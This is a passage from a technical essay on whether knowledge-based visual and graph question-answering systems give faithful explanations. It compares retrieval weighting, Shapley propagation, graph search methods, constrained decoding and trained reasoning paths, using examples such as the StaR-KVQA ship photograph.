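| A zoo's opening hours | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| The classification of giraffes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The history of zoology | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.75 |

The answer "yes" has a probability of 0.75, and all three passages contribute to it. The passage on opening hours contributes the most, so a system that cited its largest contributor would cite that passage. But if the system had fetched only the other two passages, their weights would rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the probability of "yes" would be 0.90. The passage on opening hours therefore lowered the probability of "yes" even though it contributed the most to it.

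The formula also holds for a model that ignores the passages. If $p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)$ is 0.75 for every passage, the total is 0.75 whatever the weights are, because they add up to 1. The answer then comes entirely from the question and the model's parametric knowledge.

At least the products in this formula can be calculated separately. Many later systems put all the fetched passages into one prompt, and the model computes a single probability from the whole text, with no separate term for each passage. The model also turns the words into embeddings. Yang and colleagues warn that knowledge can drift from its original meaning in this step, so even a passage the model uses may not contribute what a human reader would take from it.

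TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, measured how often a language model answers correctly even though retrieval failed. They generated 108 questions of the form "how are X and Y related?" for a small knowledge graph of 2,839 triples. They excluded 12 questions that named nothing in the graph from this analysis, and ran each of the other 96 through five retrieval methods, passing the results to a language model. In 70 of the 480 runs, the retriever fetched fewer than half of the entities in the question. The fetched facts contained the correct answer in 44.3% of those runs, but the language model answered correctly in 77.1% of them.

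So in about a third or more of these runs, the model answered correctly even though the retrieved facts did not contain the full answer. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge. Partial evidence may explain some of these cases, because they counted the evidence as present only if it included every entity in the correct answer, but marked the model right if it named just one. Judging the retriever by the final answers would therefore have made it seem much better than it was.

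### Explanations that do not join up

Connecting several models adds a problem that no single model has. Suppose a captioning network and a language model each came with a perfect explanation of its own output. One explanation identifies the pixels that led to the word "giraffes" in the caption. The other shows that the language model answered yes mainly because of the word "enclosure", which it associated with zoos. The two explanations do not form a path from photograph to answer, because they concern different words. To connect them, someone would have to know which parts of the caption mattered to the language model and then trace those parts back to the photograph.

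*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes a way to explain the output of a series of models that pass numbers to one another. In its example, a bank decides on loans using a model whose inputs include a credit score and a fraud score, each from another company's model. Explaining only the bank's model would show an applicant that the credit score mattered, but not what had determined that score.

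Their method builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To explain a prediction, it compares the applicant with a baseline, such as another applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's. An input's effect can depend on which others have already been switched, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

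$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{P}\big[v(S_i^P \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^P)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $P$ is one of the $m!$ orders, $S_i^P$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the model's output after switching the inputs in a set. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's.

Calculating this exactly for a whole chain of models is slow and needs access to all of them. Chen and colleagues approximate it by working backwards, one model at a time. Suppose the applicant's credit score is 700 and the baseline's is 600, and the bank's model attributes 0.20 of its prediction to that difference. The credit company's own explanation attributes 60 of the 100 points to prompt payments and 40 to the age of the applicant's accounts. The method divides the 0.20 in the same proportions, which gives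 0.12 to prompt payments and 0.08 to the age of the accounts. In general, if a score $s$ differs from its baseline $s_0$ and receives a share $\psi_s$ of the final prediction, an input $j$ to that score receives

$$\psi_j = \phi_j \cdot \frac{\psi_s}{s - s_0}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the part of $s - s_0$ that the credit company attributes to $j$. The shares still add up to the right total at every stage. The companies need not reveal their models to one another, though they do have to cooperate and agree on the baselines.

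Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with real credit data. An explanation of the bank's model alone ranked the fraud and credit scores among the most important inputs. After passing the shares back, they could see which inputs had contributed to those scores, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account. To check the results, they hid the five inputs with the largest shares and measured how much the prediction changed. Their method did about as well as the best alternatives, which need access to every model, and was several orders of magnitude faster.

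The method has limits even for numbers. If the applicant's credit score equals the baseline's, the rule passes nothing back, although good payments and new accounts may have had large effects that cancelled out. Averaging over many baselines, as Chen and colleagues recommend, reduces this problem. They also acknowledge that their approximation may lack desirable properties that exact methods guarantee, such as giving identical explanations for two models with identical outputs. They suggest using the method for debugging and finding leads to investigate, but prefer exact methods or interpretable models, where feasible, for high-stakes decisions.

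The choice of baseline also changes the result. Chen and colleagues explained a prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex were prominent. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are legitimate, but they answer different questions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the broader criticism that, although the Shapley value is provably the only method with certain desirable properties, there are many ways to apply it to a model, and they give different results.

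The larger obstacle for a system like PICa is that its models pass text to one another. The rule divides by the difference between two scores, and there is no obvious way to divide by the difference between two captions. Even if there were, the result would show only how much each part of the photograph mattered. It would omit the facts that connect giraffes with zoology, because those are in the language model's weights and not in any model's input.

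### When one model's text becomes another's evidence

Text creates a further difficulty, because a passage from an encyclopaedia and a paragraph that a model has just written look alike. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MaS-VQA*, describe a system that combines the two on purpose. It fetches five passages about the image, selects key phrases from them and masks the parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Call all this material $E$. A multimodal language model receives the image, the question and $E$, with instructions to write two to five sentences of useful background but not to answer the question. The same model then receives everything again, along with its own paragraph $U$, and answers:

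$$U = f_\theta(I, Q, E), \qquad A = f_\theta(I, Q, E, U)$$

Mao and colleagues describe $U$ as "supplementary evidence", and it improves the results. On one test, adding the paragraph raised accuracy from 38.4% to 41.3%, so it must have changed some of the answers.

In one example, the photograph shows an orchid, and the question is which ancient civilisation, along with Greece, shaped the culture of the continent where the plant grows. Without the paragraph, the system answered "Minoan". With the paragraph, which identified the orchid as a European species and mentioned "ancient civilizations such as Greece and Rome", it correctly answered "Rome". None of the phrases selected from the passages mentions Rome, so the model that wrote the paragraph probably supplied it from its weights. That model had been instructed not to answer the question, but its paragraph contained the answer anyway.

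Another question was whether the plant in a photograph was abundant or scarce on chalk. The system changed its answer from "scarce" to "abundant", again correctly, after the model wrote that the plant was native to chalky soil. The paragraph names a species that thrives in such soil and suggests that the pictured plant does too, based on its form and surroundings. It also cites the masked image as evidence, but that image showed a plant in grassy terrain and could hardly have shown what the soil was made of.

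The sentences in $U$ do not show where their claims came from. Some claims restate a retrieved passage, some describe the image and some come from the model's weights, and one sentence often mixes these sources. Deng and colleagues credit hybrid systems like this one with combining structured facts and reasoning. But although the text is readable at every stage, an error in $U$ would reach the final step in the same form as a fact.

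### Logging what passes between components

Defenders of modular systems reply that these problems come from careless record-keeping, and that a pipeline can save everything its components exchange. *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2025) uses Qanary, a framework that saves these exchanges for questions in text. Each component fetches its input from a shared database with a SPARQL query and writes its output back as triples that identify the component and the time, often with a confidence score. For example, a component might record, with a confidence of 0.9, that a word in the question refers to DBpedia's entry for giraffes.

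The log is a small knowledge graph of what happened. Schiese and colleagues argue that this gives modular systems a decisive advantage over single models, because people can examine each stage separately. A pipeline that answers questions about images could keep the same kind of log, storing the caption, the passages with their similarity scores and any paragraph a model had written, each marked with its source. For MaS-VQA, the source label would at least show a reader that $U$ was the model's own text.

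Logs of this kind are hard to read, so Schiese and colleagues turned them into sentences, using either fixed templates or the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three experts rated the template versions about 3.7 out of 5 on average and mostly preferred the language models' versions. But in a preliminary study, the language models misused the logged data to varying degrees. A language model's summary of a log is itself the output of a neural model, so someone still has to check it against the log.

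TRIAGE goes further and tests the logged data for faults. For a system that retrieves facts from a knowledge graph, it makes five checks in order:

1. Does the graph contain the entities in the question?
2. Did the retriever fetch them?
3. Does a path connect them within the fetched facts?
4. Does the answer name the relation between entities that the fetched facts connect?
5. Do the fetched facts contain the entities in the answer?

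The first check to fail shows where to start looking. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues give the example "Did the director of Inception also direct Interstellar?" Both films are in the graph and the retriever fetches both, but no path connects them because the graph has separate nodes for "Christopher Nolan" and "Chris Nolan". Merging the two nodes fixes this. The first three checks don't depend on the answer, so a system can run them before the language model and give a warning if one fails. That would catch many cases in which retrieval failed but the answer was right.

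TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues state that the checks show which condition failed, "not why". Even when every check passes, the path connecting two entities may have nothing to do with the question. The last two checks only compare the answer with the fetched facts, so a model that did not use those facts and answered from its weights would pass them as long as it named the same entities and relation.

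Qanary's logs have the same limitation. They record what each component received and produced but not the computation inside it, and Schiese and colleagues say that neural models within the components make this worse. A log can show that a passage about giraffes reached the language model, but not that the model used it. Logs do make it possible to intervene partway through the pipeline. Someone can change "giraffes" to "zebras" in a stored caption, or remove a passage, and rerun the pipeline from that point. With a single multimodal model, they can change only the image and the question.

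## The view that the answer should be computed on the graph

A designer can rebuild the system so that it can reach an answer only along the path it displays, rather than just logging what a model receives. Ahab sometimes worked this way. When someone asked what giraffes and zebras have in common, its answer was the categories at the end of its search, so without the links it would have had no answer. Since 2023, researchers who hold this view have been trying to restore that property in systems where language models do the searching.

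### The argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a general case against relying on separate explanations of black-box models, mostly discussing programs that score defendants, patients or borrowers. Such an explanation can't match the model on every input, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and Rudin thinks that is enough to make all the explanations untrustworthy.

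An explanation may predict a model's outputs well and still describe the wrong process. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a program that used only those two could produce similar scores.

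Rudin prefers models that "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Three rules about age and past crimes predicted who would be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

A query on a graph is the question-answering equivalent of the three rules. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of the argument that Sequeda and colleagues drew from their work with companies. On that account, a knowledge graph gives a language model three things it lacks: a formal way to check whether a generated query is valid, a basis for explaining the result, and access to data that the company governs and trusts.

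Accuracy is the weak point of this view. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and has good evidence for data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1%. That evidence does not cover photographs and free-form questions, which have no such columns. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. In knowledge-based visual question answering, PICa outscored every earlier system without using a graph. Few defenders of this view therefore propose going back to Ahab's hand-written templates. Most keep the neural models and try to limit what those models can do.

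### Letting the model write the query

The most direct method is to have a language model translate the question into a query and let a database run it. The query's result is the answer, and the database can record exactly where that answer came from. The model may still write the wrong query, but a reader can see the query it wrote.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) agree in *Reasoning on Graphs* that this approach can give more accurate and interpretable results, but note that the generated queries often fail to run and so return nothing. A graph may also lack a relation that the query needs. In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about the majority party in the country that Canberra belongs to. The language model picks sensible relations, but the graph has no "majority party" link for Australia, so the query fails.

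### Searching one hop at a time

Sun and colleagues' answer was to let the language model look around the graph as it goes. Their method, Think-on-Graph, uses beam search, which extends several partial paths at once and drops the least promising ones after each step. They kept three paths and allowed three hops. For the Canberra question, the search runs as follows:

1. The model picks out the entity that the question mentions, Canberra.
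2. A fixed database query lists every relation attached to Canberra. The model scores them and keeps "capital of", "country" and "territory".
3. Another query fetches the entities at the other end of those relations. Two of them lead to Australia and one to the Australian Capital Territory. Where a relation leads to many entities, the model scores those as well.
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it repeats the process from the new entities.

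A later round retrieves the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The graph still has no link for the majority party, but the model supplies Albanese's party from its weights and gives that as the answer. The answer therefore rests on two facts from the graph, one from the weights, and an unstated assumption that the prime minister's party has the majority.

Searching the graph with Think-on-Graph raised GPT-4's accuracy on WebQSP, a standard set of questions about the public knowledge graph Freebase, to 82.6%, from 67.3% when it reasoned in writing without a graph. The displayed paths also helped people find errors. When the system gave an outdated name for a baseball team's training stadium, the path led to the outdated triple, which a user could then correct.

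But the model could still answer without the path. If three hops don't turn up enough information, Think-on-Graph prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues examined the correct answers on three question sets and found that roughly 20% relied entirely on that knowledge. Another 7% or so combined it with facts from the graph, as in the Canberra example, so the path alone was not enough to give about a quarter of the correct answers.

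Sun and colleagues also compared the explored paths with reference queries for the same questions. On average, the paths contained every relation in the reference query for 30% of correct answers, and none of them for 21%. They take the 21% as a sign that the system found new routes to the answer. Some of those routes may well be good, but the same figure would result if the model had explored irrelevant parts of the graph and then answered from memory.

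### Planning the whole path first

In Reasoning on Graphs, the language model first writes a plan, which is a sequence of relations with no entities. For the question "Who is the child of Alice?", the plan might be *married to → father of*. A search then finds every path from Alice that fits the plan, such as Alice → Bob → Charlie. The language model reads these paths and answers "Charlie".

The plan in this example would also return Bob's children from an earlier marriage. Those answers would be wrong even though every fact on the path to them would be true.

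The model's training makes this kind of mistake likely. The question sets include answers but not correct plans, so Luo and colleagues trained the model on the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in the question and the right answer. The shortest path does not always show why the answer is right. Suppose a question asks in which country someone's mother was born, and the person is also a citizen of that country. The shortest path runs through the person's citizenship, so the model learns a plan that will fail for anyone whose mother was born outside their country of citizenship.

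Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieved paths can be noisy or irrelevant, so they give all the paths to a language model to pick out the important ones, rather than simply taking the entities at the ends of the paths as answers. This probably improves the answers, but the last step then takes place inside a neural network.

### Restricting the next token

A plan can also call for links that the graph doesn't have. A follow-up paper, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), cites an analysis that put the rate of hallucination errors in Reasoning on Graphs at 33%. Its new method prevents the model from writing a path that isn't in the graph.

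Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Graph-Constrained Reasoning sets a token's probability to zero if adding it would mean the text no longer follows a path in the knowledge graph.

To do this, it first lists every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question and writes each one out as text. It stores the results in a prefix tree, which merges texts for as long as they begin the same way. One of the paper's test questions is "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?", about an American football player. A much reduced tree for it, with whole names in place of tokens, might look like this:

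```
JaMarcus Russell
├── place of birth ── Mobile ── state ── Alabama
└── profession ── athlete
```

Let $q$ be the question, $w$ a path made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and $a$ an answer. The probability of writing that path and then that answer is

$$P(a, w \mid q) = P(a \mid q, w)\,\prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i})\; C(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

where $w_{<i}$ is the path up to that point. The constraint $C$ is 1 if adding $w_i$ still gives the beginning of some path in the tree, and 0 if it doesn't. Some invented probabilities show the effect:

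| Path so far | Next step | Model's probability | $C$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaMarcus Russell → | place of birth | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| | profession | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| | hometown | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → | Tampa | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mobile | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| JaMarcus Russell → profession → | athlete | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

The model gives Tampa a higher probability than Mobile, but Tampa is not in the tree at that point, so the model has to write Mobile. The path to Mobile then has a probability of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The path to "athlete" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, so it ranks higher, although it doesn't help answer the question. The formula as written removes the probability of a false continuation without reassigning it to the relevant alternative. In practice the method keeps the ten best paths, so it would keep both.

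The Tampa example comes from a real error. Without the tree, the model wrote that Russell's place of birth was Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer was correct but contradicted the path, so the path is very unlikely to have produced it.

Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it exists in the graph, which is a much weaker condition than Jacovi and Goldberg's. With the constraint on, all the paths behind correct answers were faithful. With it off, only 48.1% of them were faithful on Complex WebQuestions, a harder question set, yet the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. If a model is right just as often with invented paths as with real ones, many of its answers probably don't come from the paths. On WebQSP, though, accuracy fell without the constraint, so real paths seem to have helped with some answers there.

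The factor $P(a \mid q, w)$ also has no $C$, so once the path is complete, the model writes its answer freely. The ten paths and ten tentative answers then go to a second, general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT, which gives the final answer. On Complex WebQuestions, 61.1% of the full system's answers were correct, compared with 32.8% when Luo and colleagues left out the second model and took the tentative answers as final. The system does not record which of the ten paths the second model relied on.

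Another of their experiments shows that a path can be real without being relevant. They applied the same constraint to a small language model before and after training it to choose paths, and ChatGPT gave the final answers. The system found a correct answer to 28% of the WebQSP questions with the untrained model and about 93% with the trained one, although the tree guaranteed that every path was real in both cases. ChatGPT scored 59% without the graph, so real but badly chosen paths, along with the guesses attached to them, appear to have made its answers worse. This supports the view in one respect, since it suggests that ChatGPT's answers depended on what it received.

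The trained system still sometimes made the same kind of mistake. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents, it followed a path through a government position she had held to Queensland, which it gave as the answer. The correct answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane. Each link on the path was in the graph, but the path had nothing to do with electorates. Luo and colleagues list irrelevant paths among the method's limitations, along with missing and incorrect facts in the graph.

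### Paths that start from a picture

Some systems for questions about images leave no final step to a language model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Show You Step by Step*, describe the Graph Routing Network, which works on a graph that joins the contents of the picture with outside facts. At each step it holds a score for every entity, which represents how likely that entity is to be the answer. It then focuses on certain keywords in the question and uses them to compute a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from each entity to each other one. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the row of scores at step $t$ and $T_t$ is the matrix, the simplest form of the update is

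$$\mathbf{e}_{t+1} = \mathbf{e}_t\, T_t$$

The question "Which science studies the animal in this picture?" can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. The network first focuses on "animal" and scores "giraffe" 0.9 and "tree" 0.1. It then focuses on "science" and "studies", and computes a probability of 0.8 for moving from giraffe to zoology, 0.2 for giraffe to Africa, and 1.0 for tree to botany. The new scores are 0.72 for zoology, 0.18 for Africa and 0.10 for botany, so the answer is zoology.

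If two routes led to zoology, its score would be the sum of two products, much like a provenance polynomial, and a reader could see how much each route contributed. KRISP's non-linear updates prevent a reader from separating the contributions this way. However, the scores don't explain why the network assigned 0.8 to the step to zoology, because it computes the matrix from embeddings of the question. On KRVQA, a set of questions that require several steps, the Graph Routing Network beat earlier systems, including the multimodal language models of the time, by a large margin. It can also give answers that never appeared in its training data, because any entity in the graph can get the highest score.

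In *Open-Set Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering with Inference Paths*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) present GATHER, a system designed to answer with any of the 516,782 entities in ConceptNet and show a path to each answer. GATHER starts from objects in the picture and words in the question, and collects neighbours up to two hops away until it has a graph of 1,000 nodes. A neural network cuts these to 100. GATHER then takes 200 random walks of at most three steps through the remaining graph, and another network ranks the resulting paths. The answer is the entity at the end of a path, so every answer comes with a path.

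GATHER's first choice was correct for 24.9% of questions. A conventional system that chose from about 5,000 prepared answers scored 39.4%, but it could answer almost none of the 166 questions whose answers were missing from the training data. GATHER's top ten included a right answer for only 3% of those 166. On a set of 492 partly unfamiliar questions, PICa scored 30.5% and GATHER 7.6%.

Some of GATHER's paths make more sense than others. For a photograph with the question "Name the type of birds shown in this picture?", its highest-ranked path was beach → sea → seagull, which is sensible, although most people would identify a gull by its appearance. The third was lamp → leg → seagull. Both paths end in the right answer, and any path that did so counted as correct in training. Nobody had marked which paths made sense, and Gan and colleagues say that convincing paths would need such annotations.

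The network that ranks the paths also receives a summary of the image and the question. It could learn to recognise the seagull from the image and give a high score to any path that ends at the seagull. The middle of the path would then not affect the answer, even though the system needs a complete path to answer.

### Programs in place of paths

A path is a poor way to record some kinds of reasoning, such as counting. In *Augmented Vision-Language Models*, Davis, Sadiq and colleagues (2025) review systems that connect vision-language models to outside tools. They note that models of images and text often do poorly at exact counts, calculation and spatial relations. Some systems look up stored facts, while others compute new ones, for instance by running a program.

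In a visual program, a language model writes a few lines of code whose functions are image-recognition tools, and a computer runs the code. VisProg in 2022 and ViperGPT in 2023 were early systems of this type. For the question "Are there more giraffes than zebras?", the program might be:

```
giraffes = detect(photo, "giraffe")
zebras   = detect(photo, "zebra")
answer   = len(giraffes) > len(zebras)
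```

This comes close to what defenders of the view want. The answer follows from two counts by a rule anyone can check, and the system can save the two lists. If the detector has missed a giraffe, a user can see the omission, add the giraffe and rerun the last line. As in Ahab, nothing explains how the detector found the animals. The language model may also have written the wrong program.

The zoology question is harder, because no image tool contains the fact that zoology is the study of animals. A program for it might be:

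```
animal = name(detect(photo, "animal"))
answer = ask("Is zoology related to the " + animal + "?")
```

Here `ask` sends a sentence to a language model, so the link from giraffe to zoology is again stored in a network's weights. In the extreme case, the whole program is `answer = ask(photo, question)`. The computer runs that program and it produces the answer, but the record contains only the question, the picture and the answer. How much a visual program reveals therefore depends on how much work its functions do. Davis and colleagues favour letting the model learn when and how to call its tools, because hand-written rules for this are rigid. A model with that freedom can also pass most of a question to a single opaque function.

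### Which step settles the answer

All these systems show a path or a program. They differ in whether the answer has to agree with it:

| Design | What gives the final answer | Can the answer depart from the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated query | The database | No |
| Think-on-Graph | A language model, sometimes without the graph | Yes |
| Reasoning on Graphs | A language model that reads the retrieved paths | Yes |
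| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | A second language model that reads ten paths | Yes |
| Graph Routing Network | The entity with the highest score | No |
| GATHER | The end of a path | No |
| Visual program | The program's last line | No, but that line may call a language model |

The answer can depart from the path only in the three methods that end with a language model, and their guarantee covers only the path. To test whether the answer depends on the path in these methods, someone has to change the graph and see whether the answer changes to match. In the other methods, the answer has to follow the path, but the path may still be a bad reason for it, as in the example of the lamp and the leg.

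### When a query's explanation leaves out the reason

Nasir and colleagues built a system with no neural network for stock-market data from Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia. It uses fixed rules to search a knowledge graph for events such as an unusual reaction to a company announcement. For each finding, it gathers and prints the observations that support it.

The rule counts a reaction as unusual if the company's return around the announcement is at least 2% in either direction or its trading volume is at least 1.5 times the usual level. Suppose the return was 0.8% and the volume was 1.9 times the usual level (the figures are invented). The rule correctly selects the event because of the volume. But in the first version of the system, the code that built the bundle attached only the return, so a reader would have seen a correct finding with a 0.8% return as its evidence, which is below the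 2% threshold.

This happened in two of the system's 21 findings, both from Pakistan. The graphs had passed all their structural checks, which confirm, for example, that each observation has exactly one numerical value and covers some period of time. A separate audit found the two omissions by comparing the evidence for each finding with the rule's condition. Nasir and colleagues later reproduced them with a test that checks each condition on the whole graph, on the observations listed as support for the finding, and on the bundle that the reader receives. The bundle was sufficient for 19 of the 21 findings. The other two came out as "unknown" because the return failed its test and the volume was missing. After the team changed the code to include the volume, the bundle was sufficient for all 21.

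Two out of 21 is too few to estimate how common such omissions are, and Nasir and colleagues warn that some of the market data is only illustrative. But the case shows that a system can compute an answer entirely on a graph and still display the wrong part of the computation. The query and the explanation are separate pieces of code, so someone has to check that they match.

The same case also offers a good argument for the graph, because the check was possible only when a rule specified exactly what would make a finding true. When ChatGPT chooses among ten paths, there is no written condition to test its choice against. Nasir and colleagues applied the same three-part test to waiting times at 532 English healthcare providers, where the condition was that at least 92% of waiting patients had waited no more than 18 weeks. Of these providers, 91 met the target and 441 did not, and the counts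 behind all of these results matched the official workbook. Another provider on the official list had no usable data, and the test reported it as unknown instead of counting it as a failure.

The audit that first revealed the omissions misses some errors. Nasir and colleagues made five deliberate changes to the stock-market graphs. The structural checks detected none of them, and the audit detected three: a number altered so that the condition no longer held, an observation moved to the wrong period, and a required observation removed from a bundle. It missed a number that was wrong but still met the condition, and a value credited to the wrong source.

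## The view that the model should write out its path or cite its evidence

Analysts can write down in advance what makes a market reaction unusual because they know which figures they will have, but nobody can do the same for every question someone might ask about a photograph. Ahab had 23 templates. GATHER could answer with any of half a million entities, but it was right only about a quarter of the time. A language model has learned from far more text than any graph contains, and it will produce an answer to any question, however it is worded. Some researchers therefore have the model answer the question and state its steps or sources in a form that people can check.

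A written path might be enough because readers can check it as they would a mathematical proof, line by line and without knowing how its author found it. If every fact in the path is true and the facts together establish the answer, a reader can accept the answer whatever happened inside the network. But a proof contains nearly everything needed to check it, while a claim such as "giraffes are herbivores" has to be compared with evidence outside the text. A citation directs the reader to that evidence, unlike a path written from memory.

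### One model that plans, explains and chooses

Wen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe *StaR-KVQA*, a system that writes its path from memory. Their paper, also titled *StaR-KVQA*, was published in 2026 by CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The system looks nothing up because sending users' photographs to outside services can breach their privacy, searches take time and money, and an error in one component of a pipeline spreads to the next.

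The method makes its own training data from photographs, questions and reference answers. A single multimodal language model does most of the work:

1. It writes several pairs of paths for each question. A vision path lists things to look for in the picture, and a text path leads from there towards the answer. For "Which breed of dog is this?", the vision path might be *dog.color → dog.coat_length → dog.size* and the text path *dog.size → dog.breed_group → dog.breed*.
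2. It writes an explanation for each pair, with instructions to mention at least one item from the vision path and one step from the text path. A simple comparison of words discards explanations that have too little in common with their paths.
3. It ranks the results by whether an answer follows from the paths and explanation, whether the explanation is coherent and concise, and whether it cites the paths. The best set goes forward.
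4. The researchers add the reference answer to that set and fine-tune the model on the result, which means they train it further to produce the whole sequence.

The fine-tuned model then writes both paths, an explanation and an answer in one go. With $P$ for the two paths, $C$ for the explanation and $a$ for the answer, the probability of the sequence is

$$p(P, C, a \mid I, Q) = p(P \mid I, Q)\; p(C \mid I, Q, P)\; p(a \mid I, Q, P, C)$$

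Fine-tuning raises this product on the training examples. The last factor depends on the image $I$ and the question $Q$ as well as on the path and explanation. A model can therefore do well, with no penalty in training, by writing a path that resembles the training paths and then choosing its answer from the image and question alone.

In Wen and colleagues' formulas, the first three steps also do not use the reference answer. The training data can therefore pair an explanation that leads to one answer with a different answer, and the model would learn to write such pairs.

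### What the paths did for accuracy

Wen and colleagues applied their method to three fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3. They tested it mainly on OK-VQA, a set of 14,055 questions about photographs that require outside knowledge to answer. KRISP and PICa had been tested on the same set. They also tested their method on FVQA, whose questions volunteers had written from stored facts.

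| System | OK-VQA | FVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before fine-tuning | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on answers only | 76.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on answers reworded in its own style (SDFT) | 82.6% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 73.4% |
| StaR-KVQA with Qwen | 91.5% | 82.8% |
| StaR-KVQA with Llama | 90.0% | 80.2% |
| StaR-KVQA with Gemma | 91.9% | 81.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.3% on OK-VQA is relative. StaR-KVQA scored 91.9% and the strongest rival 82.6%, a difference of 9.3 percentage points, or 9.0 if both methods use Qwen. The training also carried over to new questions. Qwen scored 85.5% on OK-VQA after StaR-KVQA training on FVQA alone, whereas training on only FVQA's answers lowered its score to 67.5%.

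To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wen and colleagues removed them one at a time, rebuilt the training data and trained the models again. These are the results on OK-VQA:

| Version | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.5% | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| No vision path | 92.7% | 70.0% | 86.9% |
| No text path | 83.7% | 72.8% | 87.8% |
| Neither path | 87.5% | 72.6% | 89.1% |
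| No explanation | 87.5% | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Random choice instead of ranking | 91.8% | 72.2% | 91.9% |

With Qwen, removing the vision path raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. The model still received the photograph, so it must have got the visual details it needed directly from the image or through the explanation. Readers who see a vision path in the full version's output may therefore be wrong to assume that the answer depended on it.

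This doesn't prove that the full version ignores its vision path, because the model without one had learned to answer without it. A proper test would alter the path the full version has written and let the model continue from there. The gain of 1.1 points could also be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run, and on FVQA the same change lowered Qwen's score by 8.4 points.

The paths also seem to account for only part of the benefit. Without either path, Qwen kept about three-quarters of its improvement over the original model. Llama depended much more on the full method, but its results are erratic. Choosing its training examples at random instead of by rank cut its FVQA score to 49.2%, well below the 66.1% it had before fine-tuning, so some of its training runs may have gone badly. Training on traces can help a model answer, but these comparisons provide little evidence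 about whether a particular written path contributed to the answer below it.

### A ship that could not have been there

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of grey ships at a dock, one with L3005 on its hull, and a question asking which sea it shows. StaR-KVQA wrote this:

```
vision path: ship.hull_number → ship.name → location.island_group
text path:   location.island_group → location.ocean → ocean.name
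```

According to the model's explanation, L3005 is the British landing ship Sir Galahad, which sank near the Falkland Islands during the Falklands War, so the sea is the South Atlantic. The model gave "atlantic, pacific" as its possible answers. Wen and colleagues present this as a success because "atlantic" was the most common reference answer. They contrast it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the original Gemma, which both answered "Persian Gulf".

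The name Sir Galahad matches the number on the hull, but the Falklands seem the wrong location for the photograph, which Gemma describes as showing a large gantry crane, stacks of shipping containers and flat, arid land. Argentine aircraft wrecked that Sir Galahad in the Falklands in June 1982, but this does not indicate where someone photographed it in dock.

A second Sir Galahad, with the same hull number, entered service in 1987 and took aid to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003. Gemini gave Umm Qasr as the location of the photograph. That answer is not certain either, because Gemini may have recalled the ship's best-known voyage, much as StaR-KVQA recalled the loss of the earlier ship. But it is at least consistent with the crane, the containers and the dry land in the photograph.

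The ten reference answers for this question don't settle the matter. Four are "atlantic", two are "dock of red sea", two are "kamchatka" and two are "philippine". The people who supplied them were evidently guessing, and StaR-KVQA's answer matched the most common guess.

An earlier version of *StaR-KVQA*, submitted to ICLR 2026, has the same photograph, much the same explanation and the same two answers, but a different vision path: *scene.environment → scene.body of water → body of water.name*. This path doesn't mention a ship, a hull number or an island group. The two outputs may come from different runs, but the model could evidently write the Falklands explanation without first writing the path that seems to lead to it.

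The earlier version prints eleven outputs from fine-tuned models, on five questions. All eleven include the commonest reference answer, but in eight of them the explanation leads to something else or to no answer at all:

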